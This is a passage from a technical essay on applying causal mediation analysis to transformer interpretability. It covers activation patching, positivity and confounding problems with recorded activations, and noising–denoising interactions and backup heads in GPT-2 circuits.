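Positivity is not needed either, because researchers can insert an activation into a run where it would never occur naturally, although the network's response may then be hard to interpret. Sampling is still a source of uncertainty. The calculation gives the exact effect for a given pair of prompts, but the average over 2,873 sentences about professions may not hold for other kinds of text.

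### Does the residual stream create a recanting witness?

Avin and colleagues proved that separate experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness, a variable that must take its treatment value along one path and its reference value along another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that every component of a transformer meets this condition. The effect through an attention head, for example, requires the incoming stream to have its treatment value where it enters the head but its reference value where it bypasses the head. They therefore suspect that patching may not isolate what a component contributes.

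They are right about the structure of the graph, but the theorem covers only experiments that give each unit one treatment, so it does not prevent us from computing the effect. Avin and colleagues' definitions imply that, within a fully specified causal model, the values of the background variables determine whether a counterfactual statement is true. For a language model, we know all the functions, and the input sentence supplies those values. In the infection example, we never saw the same patient's infection both with and without the drug, but we can run a network twice and see both values.

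We can even compute the effects that are not identifiable in the reading programme. Suppose an earlier head, L, affects a later head, M, and both affect the score. To isolate the path A → L → M → Y, we need four runs:

1. Run the reference prompt and record the score, Y(0).
2. Run the treatment prompt and record L(1).
3. Run the reference prompt with L patched to L(1), and record the value that M takes as a result.
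4. Run the reference prompt with M patched to that value and L left alone, and subtract Y(0) from the score.

L has its treatment value in the third run and its reference value in the fourth, as a recanting witness requires. This kind of procedure is called path patching, and Geiger and colleagues include it in their theory as a series of patches in which later patches use the results of earlier ones.

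Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own proof supports this, since it shows that denoising a head gives the path-specific effect through that head with the bypass at its reference values. They compute this effect for every head they study. They are right that noising also includes the mediated interaction, but that concerns which effect researchers choose to measure. The theorem would become an obstacle again if researchers could run each sentence through the network only once, with one version of the prompt.

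## Why do the assumptions fail when activations are only recorded?

Patching requires a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts, while recording requires only one run per prompt. Researchers can log a model's activations and outputs over thousands of prompts and then estimate direct and indirect effects statistically, as an epidemiologist would from patients' records. But these estimates depend on all the assumptions that patching makes unnecessary, and a neural network violates some of them more severely than a group of patients does.

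An activation can be strongly associated with a behaviour without helping to produce it. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 neurons whose activity statistically distinguished literary prose from AI-generated text, but removing these neurons often improved the model's literary writing. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes a common way to rank neurons from recordings, which divides each neuron's activity into levels and calculates how much information the level gives about the type of prompt. This method measures only the link from prompt to activation, so a neuron can rank first even if nothing later in the network uses its output. A mediation analysis must also estimate the activation's effect on the model's output.

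### The prompt determines the activation

Let X be the full text of a prompt. The treatment A is one feature of it, such as whether a sentence contains "man" or "nurse". The network's equations are then:

- M = g(X)
- Y = h(X, M)

Neither equation has a U term. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains, a standard network has no internal randomness, so a given input and intervention always produce the same activations and output. Language models often choose the next word at random, but only after computing the probabilities, so a score based on those probabilities does not vary.

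Consistency holds, because setting an activation to the value it already has changes nothing. The other conditions depend on which covariates we adjust for. We cannot adjust for all of X, since X includes the treatment. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) illustrates this with emails. The text of an email determines whether it is polite or rude, so given the whole text, the probability of politeness is either 0 or 1.

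If C is instead the rest of the prompt, with the treatment word left blank, the treatment can vary because either "man" or "nurse" can fill the blank. The activation still cannot vary within either version, because M(0) and M(1) are each a single number for a given sentence.

Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, state the positivity condition for natural effects. Estimating Y(1, M(0)) requires that every mediator value that occurs without treatment at a given level of C also occur with treatment at that level. If each version of a sentence produces a single activation value, this means M(0) must equal M(1). Positivity therefore holds only for sentences whose activation is unchanged by the treatment, and for those sentences the indirect effect is zero.

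If we describe the prompt less fully, for example by its topic, positivity may hold, because prompts on the same topic produce many different activations. But the details we leave out influence both the activation and the output, so they are unmeasured confounders.

| Covariates | Mediator ignorability | Positivity for the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the prompt except the treatment | Holds, because nothing is left to vary | Fails wherever the treatment changes the activation |
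| The topic or another summary | Generally fails, because other parts of the prompt affect both activation and output | May hold |

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows how strong this kind of confounding can be. Researchers trained a small language model to report the activity of its own neurons. On ordinary text, its reports correlated closely with the true values, but the correlation was low when the researchers changed the activations directly. The model was probably inferring the neurons' usual activity from the text, which influenced both the neurons and the reports.

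### A neuron that does nothing

A small invented log shows both sides of the problem. It contains 1,000 comments and a model's replies to them, with 250 comments of each kind:

| Swear word (A) | Hostile comment | Neuron active (M) | Toxic reply (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The neuron responds to swear words and to hostility, but no later part of the network uses its output. Replies are toxic only because comments are hostile. Swear words have no effect on toxicity, either directly or through the neuron.

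Without covariates, the mediation formula estimates Y(0, M(1)) from comments that contain no swear word but activate the neuron. These comments are all hostile and all receive toxic replies, so the formula gives a toxicity rate of 100%. The actual rate without swear words is 50%, so the estimated pure indirect effect is 50 percentage points, even though the neuron has no effect on the replies.

If we adjust for hostility, we can't compute the formula for friendly comments. The neuron is active in them only when they contain a swear word, so we have no records of it being active in a friendly comment without one. In hostile comments the neuron is always active, so the swear word has no effect on it. Patching would solve the problem for friendly comments, because we could activate the neuron on one without a swear word and see that the reply stays harmless.

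### Why more data does not help

In studies of patients, the conflict between positivity and adjusting for confounding is usually a matter of degree. *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains that, for ordinary treatment effects, adding covariates makes ignorability more plausible but also makes the treatment easier to predict, which makes positivity less plausible. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that, in several settings, the usual form of positivity requires the treated and untreated groups to become almost identical in their average characteristics as the number of covariates grows.

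Two patients with the same medical history can take different amounts of aspirin for reasons unrelated to their recovery, such as whether the local pharmacy was open. This leftover variation lets us estimate the effect of aspirin. A network's activation has no such variation once we account for everything in the prompt that affects it.

Chatton and colleagues distinguish such structural violations of positivity from gaps that occur by chance. They study whether religious involvement mediates the effect of childhood violence on violence in students' own relationships. Their sample included 16 students aged 45 or over who had experienced childhood violence and whose fathers had relatively little education. None of these students had the lowest level of religious involvement, compared with 18% of similar students who had not experienced childhood violence. A larger sample might well fill that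 gap, but Chatton and colleagues stress that no statistical procedure can fix a structural violation.

Chatton and colleagues suggest several responses to chance violations, but these do not help much with recorded activations. One is to split the total effect in whichever way leaves fewer gaps in the data. In the neuron example, we can estimate Y(0, M(1)) from the data but not Y(1, M(0)), and the estimate is wrong. Another is to use a regression to extrapolate to combinations missing from the data. This works only if the regression has the right shape far from the recorded cases, and if we could run the network on the missing combinations, we would not need the regression. A third is to leave out weak confounders, but in a network the omitted wording may be the main cause of the output.

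Gui and Veitch propose a more selective approach for text. They train a language model to predict each document's outcome twice, once as if it had the treatment and once as if it didn't, and adjust only for these two predictions. This discards wording that reveals the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. In their email example, we could then compare polite and rude emails that are alike in the ways that affect response times, even though their text differs.

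To do the same for an activation, we would need some part of the prompt that changes the activation and affects the output only through that activation. This assumption is hard to justify in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information from the prompt around every component. Checking the assumption would require patching.

### Earlier layers are confounders too

Even if we could account for every relevant part of the original prompt, the treatment would still change activations in earlier layers, which affect both the chosen activation and, by other routes, the output. These earlier activations are treatment-induced confounders, like reading skill in the school's programme.

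*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Earlier layers may encode another concept that influences both the activation and the refusal. The recordings would look the same whether the activation caused the refusal or only accompanied it.

Recording the earlier layers too brings back the positivity problem. If L is the whole residual stream entering an attention layer, it determines the output of every head in that layer. If L is only part of the stream, the rest can still confound the relationship.

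The alternatives that help with treatment-induced confounders in people do not solve this problem. To estimate an interventional effect from records, we still need to see the relevant mediator values at each level of L. Chatton and colleagues show that positivity must then hold given the treatment, L and C together. To estimate the controlled direct effect, we also need different mediator values among otherwise comparable cases. If a stream allows only one value of the activation, we can't estimate either effect.

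Other heads in the same layer cannot affect the chosen head, but they read the same stream, so their outputs may rise and fall with its output. If we record only the chosen head, its estimated effect may include theirs. Recording all the heads helps only if their outputs vary separately. Joshi and colleagues similarly point out that if two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together in the data, no method can recover them as separate variables from that data.

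### Does topic confound the prompt and the output?

Researchers who write their own prompts can randomise the treatment, or run each sentence in both versions, as Vig and colleagues did with professions. They don't have this control with logs of existing text. Swear words may be more common in arguments about politics than in recipes, and politics may also lead a model to produce toxic replies for other reasons. Topic can therefore confound a comparison of prompts with and without swear words.

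Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, tried to adjust for topic using only recorded activations. They wanted to know whether a few MLPs or many are responsible for toxic language. They had Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini complete passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether models produce toxic text. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic.

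The treatment was the prompt, the mediator was the activation of one MLP at a time, and the outcome was the toxicity label. Fotouhi and colleagues represented each prompt by 768 numbers from RoBERTa, another language model, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the prompts into three topics. Toxicity rates for the three topics were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini.

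They then used weighting to estimate how toxic the reply to prompt q would be if the MLP had the activation that belongs to another prompt, q′. For a recorded activation n and topic x, the weight on the reply to q is:

**[f(q′ | n, x) / f(q | n, x)] × [f(q) / f(q′ | x)]**

Here f is a probability density. The first ratio is large when the activation is more typical of q′ than of q. The second adjusts for how common the prompts are, including how common q′ is within the topic. If the assumptions hold, averaging the weighted labels gives the same quantity as the mediation formula.

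The formula fails if each activation could have come from only one prompt, because f(q′ | n, x) is then zero for every other prompt. This is a serious risk when an activation has 1,536 numbers, as in Bloomz, or 3,072, as in Phi-3-mini. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that the deterministic link between prompts and activations may violate positivity and produce extreme weights. To reduce the risk, they compressed the prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They also used a method that favours even weights, and capped the most extreme 5% of values at each end.

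After the researchers adjusted for topic, the estimated effects varied less from one MLP to another, especially in Bloomz. They concluded that toxicity is less localised than it appears without the adjustment.

### What the compression costs

Compression helps with positivity by making different prompts look alike, but it does so only by discarding information. Two prompts with the same 25 numbers may differ by a single insult that changes both the activation and the reply. The topic label is unlikely to capture the insult, since each of the three groups covers a wide range of prompts, so the insult becomes an unmeasured confounder.

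The mediator also changes, because the analysis estimates the effect of a 25-number summary of the activations. Many different activations, with different consequences for the reply, may have the same summary. Principal component analysis chooses the directions along which activations vary most, not those that most affect toxicity, so it could easily lose a direction that matters only for the 5% to 8% of prompts with toxic replies.

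Adding topic as a covariate creates its own positivity problem. The formula assumes that any prompt could occur with any topic, but the three groups come from the prompts, so each full prompt can belong to only one. Compression may blur the boundaries between the groups, but that would also weaken the adjustment.

Topic becomes a confounder here when the treatment is a summary of the prompt that omits some of its wording. A language model receives only the words of the prompt, so topic can affect the reply only through those words and would not confound the effect of the complete prompt. A patched run on a given pair of prompts is not confounded in this way either, although Fotouhi and colleagues also criticise activation patching for ignoring topic. If the two prompts differ in topic, patching may reveal a component that carries topic rather than toxicity. That effect is real, but it may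 not be the one researchers wanted to measure.

Fotouhi and colleagues also do not adjust for earlier MLPs when they estimate the effect of a later one. In addition, they recorded activations while the models were generating their replies. If the recordings include activations from after the first word, toxic words already in the reply could have affected them, in which case the outcome influenced the supposed mediator.

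The study shows that estimates from recordings can change when researchers adjust for even a crude measure of topic. It gives much weaker evidence about where toxicity arises in the network. Fotouhi and colleagues planned to mask the units they had identified and check whether toxicity fell, which would test this more directly.

### Better covariates or a different network

Later work describes text in more detail than three topics can. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses features from sparse autoencoders to adjust for confounding in documents, although it does not study activations as mediators. One of its methods divides each feature into ranges and compares only documents that fall into the same ranges. It discards any group that lacks either treated or untreated documents. Using more features makes the comparisons fairer but leaves fewer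 documents to compare. Once the features describe everything an activation depends on, no comparable cases with different activations remain.

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) instead tries to keep only the words that carry the confounding. It distinguishes two kinds of positivity failure. The first comes from adjusting for irrelevant words, which makes estimation harder, and dropping those words can fix it. The second remains after adjusting only for the true confounders and makes the effect unidentifiable. Recorded activations often have the second kind, because the words that determine the activation tend to affect the output by other routes too.

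In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) attach new layers to an existing model so that all information must pass through a set of labelled concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft. They prove that this restriction makes mediator ignorability hold given the input. However, they assume that each concept's representation can vary for a given input, even though their encoder computes it from that input.

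This matters less than it would in a study of logs, because Rountree and colleagues can insert any concept representation and run the final layer to compute the output instead of inferring it from records. They need other inputs only to supply realistic values. In their evaluation, they take these from similar inputs or, if none are similar enough, from the nearest one.

### Recorded brain activity

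Neuroscientists often have to work from recordings. For example, they might want to know how much of an antidepressant's effect on behaviour passes through changes in brain activity. They can stimulate parts of the brain, but they cannot give a treated patient the exact pattern of activity that the patient would have had without the drug.

The positivity problem is less severe in a brain than in a network. Two patients with the same treatment and medical history will usually differ in brain activity, and the same patient's activity changes from day to day. But researchers rarely know what causes these differences. Poor sleep or stress could affect both brain activity and behaviour, so the variation that makes comparison possible may also confound it, even when the drug is randomised.

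Brain activity is also harder to measure, because a scan or an electrode gives thousands of indirect measurements of the relevant activity, whereas researchers can read every activation in an artificial network exactly. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multi-dimensional and Indirectly Observed Mediators* (2023) assumes that a few hidden variables generate these measurements and are the true mediator. Its method trains a neural network to infer these variables from the recordings, the treatment and any covariates, and to predict the outcome from the hidden variables. It then estimates the natural effects by simulating the hidden variables with and without treatment. Sequential ignorability and positivity must still hold for the hidden variables, which are not directly observed.

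It also requires strong assumptions about measurement. Different hidden states must produce different recordings and, for a given treatment and set of covariates, different behaviour. The second requirement rules out two brain states that lead to the same behaviour. The proof also needs more combinations of treatment and covariates as the number of hidden variables grows. A two-arm trial without covariates has only two combinations, which is enough for a single hidden variable described by a single statistic.

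Even when these conditions hold, the method recovers the hidden variables only up to a linear transformation, so each recovered variable may be a mixture of several hidden ones. If the causal assumptions also hold, researchers could estimate the effect that passes through all the hidden variables combined, but they might not be able to attribute part of it to a particular one.

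## Why do the indirect effects of single activations not add up?

Patching computes each indirect effect exactly, so it avoids the problems of working from recordings. But the effects can still be hard to interpret, because when we patch a network's components one at a time, the sum of their indirect effects can be much larger or smaller than the effect of changing the prompt.

### Two toy networks

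Suppose two networks each take an input of 1 for the treatment and 0 for the reference. In both, a component h copies the input, and so does the bypass r, which stands for everything that goes around h. The AND network outputs 1 only if h and r are both 1, and the OR network outputs 1 if at least one of them is.

| Run | h | r | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
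| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising h | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND network, noising h lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its total indirect effect is 1. Denoising h leaves the output at 0, so its pure indirect effect is 0. In the OR network, the total indirect effect is 0 and the pure indirect effect is 1. The mediated interaction is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect, so it is +1 in the AND network and −1 in the OR network.

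Patching r gives the same results as patching h, because both copy the input. Changing the input changes the output by 1 in either network. But in the AND network, the total indirect effects of h and r add up to 2, and their pure indirect effects add up to 0. In the OR network, the total indirect effects add up to 0 and the pure indirect effects to 2. If the output were instead the average of h and r, each would have an effect of 0.5 whichever way we patched it, and the effects would add up to 1, the full change in the output.

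Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use AND and OR circuits to explain why noising and denoising can find different components. In one example, an imaginary circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If both words are missing from the reference prompt, denoising the head has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, but noising the head breaks the circuit, which shows that the head matters.

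*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this. Noising finds every input to an AND gate but not every input to an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Either method finds every input to a gate that adds its inputs. Most automatic methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they can miss components that do the same job.

### Interaction as curvature

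Interactions in real networks are usually partial. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for their size. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream, just after the component has added its output, into the final score. Switching from the reference prompt to the treatment prompt changes the component's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. If z is the stream on the reference prompt, the four runs give these scores:

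- reference: Ψ(z)
- denoising: Ψ(z + δ_M)
- noising: Ψ(z + δ_B)
- treatment: Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_B)

The mediated interaction is therefore:

[Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z + δ_B)] − [Ψ(z + δ_M) − Ψ(z)]

The first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the pure indirect effect. Both measure how much Ψ changes when we move by δ_M, but from different starting points. They differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M changes as we move along δ_B. A change in slope is a second derivative, or curvature. The four streams are the corners of a parallelogram, and integrating the curvature over it gives:

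**mediated interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B**

Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number, the score is its square, z = 0, δ_M = 2 and δ_B = 1. The score is 9 on the treatment prompt, 1 after noising, 4 after denoising and 0 on the reference prompt. The total indirect effect is 9 − 1 = 8 and the pure indirect effect is 4 − 0 = 4, so the interaction is 8 − 4 = 4. The second derivative of a square is 2 everywhere, so the formula also gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4.

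The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if Ψ is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs), however different the two prompts are. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of the lengths of δ_M and δ_B and the greatest curvature in the parallelogram. When the prompts are similar, both changes tend to be small, and the interaction shrinks faster than the indirect effects. In the squared example, halving both changes reduces the interaction to a quarter.

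Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 small by gradually moving the patched activation of each of six selected attention heads from its treatment value to its reference value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as we would expect from the formula when the change in the bypass stays fixed.

They also looked for interactions in 129 small transformers built with Tracr, which compiles human-written programs into network weights. In 99 of them, they found essentially no interaction for any component or input. Tracr stores each of the program's variables in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if one operation uses both the patched variable and something else that differs between the prompts, for example to compare two counts. Researchers test circuit-finding methods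 on such networks because they already know the correct circuits. A method can therefore do well on most of these tests even if it can't handle interactions.

### How much does the choice of measure matter?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads in several models by each measure and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

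| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to a singular or plural subject | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Naming the indirect object, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Naming the indirect object, with all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Naming the indirect object, with all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
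| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree best when the two prompts are most alike, as the curvature formula predicts. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 XL, noising and denoising could produce almost unrelated lists of important heads for the same task.

The indirect-object task shows which heads the measures disagree about. The model reads a sentence such as "After John and Mary sat down, John handed the menu to" and should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", where a logit is the number a model assigns to a word before converting it to a probability. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task in GPT-2 small. Some heads in early layers detect that a name is repeated. "S-inhibition" heads then steer later heads away from the repeated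 name, and "name mover" heads copy the other name to the output.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The reference prompt in each pair had the same wording but used three new names, none of them repeated. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
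| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | Detects repetition | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest pure indirect effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest total indirect effect. For L9H6, a name mover, the two effects have opposite signs. Adding its treatment output to the reference run raises the score by about 1.1, but removing that output from the treatment run also raises the score, by about 0.5. Someone who used only noising would conclude that L9H6 was harmful.

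Denoising shows almost no effect for the heads that detect repetition. L5H5 ranks second by total indirect effect, but its pure indirect effect is close to zero. One likely reason is that "Mary" does not normally appear in the reference prompt. Restoring L5H5 may signal to later heads which position to avoid, but they still cannot copy a name that is missing from the prompt. Restoring L9H9 avoids this problem because its output already contains the right name.

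The effects behind these averages also vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect is larger than the average effect itself. For the name mover L10H0, the 95% confidence interval for the average over 1,000 pairs is narrow, from about 0.76 to 0.89, but its width implies a standard deviation of about 1.05 across individual pairs, so L10H0 may well lower the score on many of them.

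### Backup heads

Researchers had noticed a pattern like the OR network before they described it as an interaction. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that when they knocked out the name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads took over part of their function. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers". *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar result for whole layers, where knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. This was surprising because such damage never occurs in normal use, so there is no obvious reason for a model to compensate for it.

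*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to the score with the loss after researchers ablate the head, replacing its output with an unrelated one. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. They add that the compensation is usually incomplete, so noising tends to underestimate the original head's effect rather than miss it entirely.

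The experiments of Vaidyanathan and colleagues seem at first to fit this explanation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had described four of the eight backup heads as behaving like name movers. All four have a negative mediated interaction, and they rank between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect but between 15th and 128th by total indirect effect.

Ablating the name movers barely changes the total indirect effect of three of these four heads, although a backup head should matter more after that ablation. Other backup heads do have larger effects. The effect of L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 goes from lowering the score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A negative interaction means that a head's effect is smaller when the rest of the network processes the treatment prompt. This can happen even if the head is not a backup, so a negative interaction is not enough to identify one. These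 results need not exactly match those of Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who used a different method. They replaced activations with averages over many prompts and measured each head's direct effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether other components take over after an ablation. They argue that many of the components that seem to compensate were already offsetting part of the ablated component's effect. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the score, and a later component responds to that neuron by subtracting 1. Removing the neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The smaller drop looks like compensation, but the later component has only stopped subtracting.

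To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false, pairing each statement with one that had the opposite answer. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to their values on the partner statement, and at each step measured how much various later components contributed to the right answer. The contribution of a component that switched on only after damage should stay flat at first and then rise, while that of a component that always responded to the neurons should change steadily.

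The contributions of 68 of the 81 later components changed reliably and almost linearly with the neurons' activations. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted most of the variation at two steps in between. Of the 68 components, 52 opposed the neurons' signal and 16 passed it on. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

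This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, although another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. The main experiments cover one true-or-false task, and the researchers selected the later components because their weights were linked to words about truth and falsehood. We do not know how common the pattern is elsewhere.

The example of the neuron that adds 3 also shows that apparent repair can occur without an interaction. That network is linear, so noising and denoising the neuron both give an indirect effect of 2, and the mediated interaction is zero. The gap between a head's direct contribution and the loss from ablating it is not the same as the gap between its pure and total indirect effects. For L9H9, the gap between the pure and total indirect effects is almost 2.3, which linear opposition alone cannot produce.

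### Patching several components together

Researchers who have ranked components one at a time usually go on to patch them in groups. The effect of noising two components A and B together is:

**joint effect = total indirect effect of A + total indirect effect of B + cross-interaction**

In the OR network, noising h or r alone has no effect, but noising both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. In the AND network, noising either one lowers the output by 1, and noising both also lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. These signs are the opposite of those for the mediated interaction because here we start from the treatment run and noise components. A positive cross-interaction means that each component matters more once the other is noised.

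Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a clear case among the MLPs of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete a range such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops.

Replacing a larger group of activations can have a smaller effect. In the indirect-object task, replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their reference values lowers the score by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The drop was also smaller with all 144 heads on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain the difference.

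| Heads ablated | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The other 118 heads raise the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact. When it is ablated, they lower the score by about 1.08 because they push the model towards the wrong name. The usual test of a circuit ablates only the components outside it, so it would show that these heads help a little, but not that their effect reverses when the circuit is missing.

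Cross-interactions between pairs of heads can also distinguish relationships that look alike when we patch one head at a time. The heads that detect repetition and the negative name movers, which push towards the wrong name, all have positive mediated interactions. But ablating an S-inhibition head shrinks the effects of the heads that detect repetition, because their information no longer gets through. It also weakens the negative name movers' push towards the wrong name. Without L8H6, for example, the effect of L10H7 goes from −1.25 to −0.62. So every S-inhibition head has a negative cross-interaction with every head that detects repetition, and a positive one with every negative name mover.

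### What can researchers do about interactions?

The simplest response is to report both the pure and the total indirect effect, which requires only one extra patched run per component. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results for the indirect-object circuit, 14 of the 26 circuit heads are among the top 26 by pure indirect effect and 19 are among the top 26 by total indirect effect, but 23 are in at least one list. The other three have some of the most negative effects on both measures, so ranking by size without regard to sign would reveal them. However, the combined list also includes up to 19 heads from outside the circuit.

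Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating interactions as information about how a network works, not as errors to remove. In the indirect-object circuit, heads with similar jobs mostly have similar patterns of pure effects and interactions. But the researchers could recognise these patterns because earlier work had already established what the heads do. If a network spreads each job over many components, one interaction may mix several relationships. Someone could easily misread the pattern even in this well-studied circuit, where three supposed backup heads did not respond to the loss of the name movers.

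Finding every interaction would require searching over groups of heads, which quickly becomes impossible. Researchers could test all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but not its roughly 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups. Testing only pairs can miss redundancy. If any one of three heads is enough to produce the output, ablating two of them changes nothing. Wang, Variengien and colleagues kept their search manageable by first hypothesizing which heads did the same job. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest automating that step, but this would still depend on grouping the heads correctly.

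A fourth option is to use interventional effects for several mediators, which Rountree and colleagues apply to a network built around labelled concepts. Their basic version changes one concept at a time while the others keep their original values, and reports the remainder as a separate interaction term. In the AND network, h and r would each have an effect of 0, with a remainder of 1. In the OR network, they would each have an effect of 1, with a remainder of −1.

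To evaluate their network, Rountree and colleagues instead switch the concepts one after another and average each concept's effect over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. Shapley values divide the interaction among the concepts, so that they add up to the full change from switching all of them. But averaging hides the difference between the toy networks. In the AND network, whichever component we switch first has no effect and the second has an effect of 1, while in the OR network the order is reversed. Both components therefore average 0.5 in both networks, as they would if the output were the average of h and r. A Shapley value is useful for dividing up credit, but it does not show whether a component is necessary or sufficient.

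Rountree and colleagues also try to reduce interactions during training. They penalize any difference between the effect of switching on all the concepts together and the sum of their separate effects. On a task in which one aircraft follows another, training with this and three other penalties left the error almost unchanged. The share of the output's change that passed through the relevant concepts rose from 88.1% to 94.5%, but that share does not directly measure how well the effects add up. The approach also requires training new layers, so it cannot be used to explain an existing model.

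For an existing model, reporting both measures is the best place to start. When they agree, that component and its bypass do not interact on those prompts. Components within a group may still interact with each other, so researchers who want to draw conclusions about a circuit should also patch its components together.

### Is the pure effect the effect of the component alone?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the pure indirect effect as the effect that flows exclusively through the component. This is correct in that denoising keeps the bypass at its reference value, but the score still depends on that value. L5H5 has almost no pure indirect effect, possibly because the reference prompt lacks the name that later heads need to copy.

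The results can depend heavily on the reference prompt. If the researchers swap the two names instead of replacing all of them, the pure and total measures nearly agree. But L5H5, which ranked second before, then drops out of the top 26 even by total indirect effect. Swapping the names changes who gives the menu to whom but leaves the repeated name in the same position, so it has little effect on a head that tracks that position. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

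As in the drug example, the labels "pure" and "total" also depend on which condition we call the reference. The same four runs give L9H9 a pure indirect effect of 2.575, or −0.294 if we exchange the two prompts. We have no reason to prefer either number as the effect of L9H9 alone. One measures the effect of its output when the rest of the network processes a prompt with three unfamiliar names, and the other when the rest processes the original sentence.

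## Is a patched activation a well-defined intervention?

The effect of L9H9's output depends on what the rest of the network is processing, but each patched run still has a definite result. Later layers receive only the numbers we insert, so the result doesn't depend on where those numbers came from. Consistency, the condition that a value has the same effect however it was produced, therefore holds by construction for an exact activation, whereas we had to assume it for aspirin.

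Researchers usually want to conclude something broader, such as that an activation stores the position of a name. Consistency can fail for such a concept because many different activations can express the same value of it and lead to different outputs.

### One concept, several activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, built a small network by hand that illustrates this. Its activation consists of four numbers, a, b, c and d, which feed three units:

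- unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2: b − 0.5
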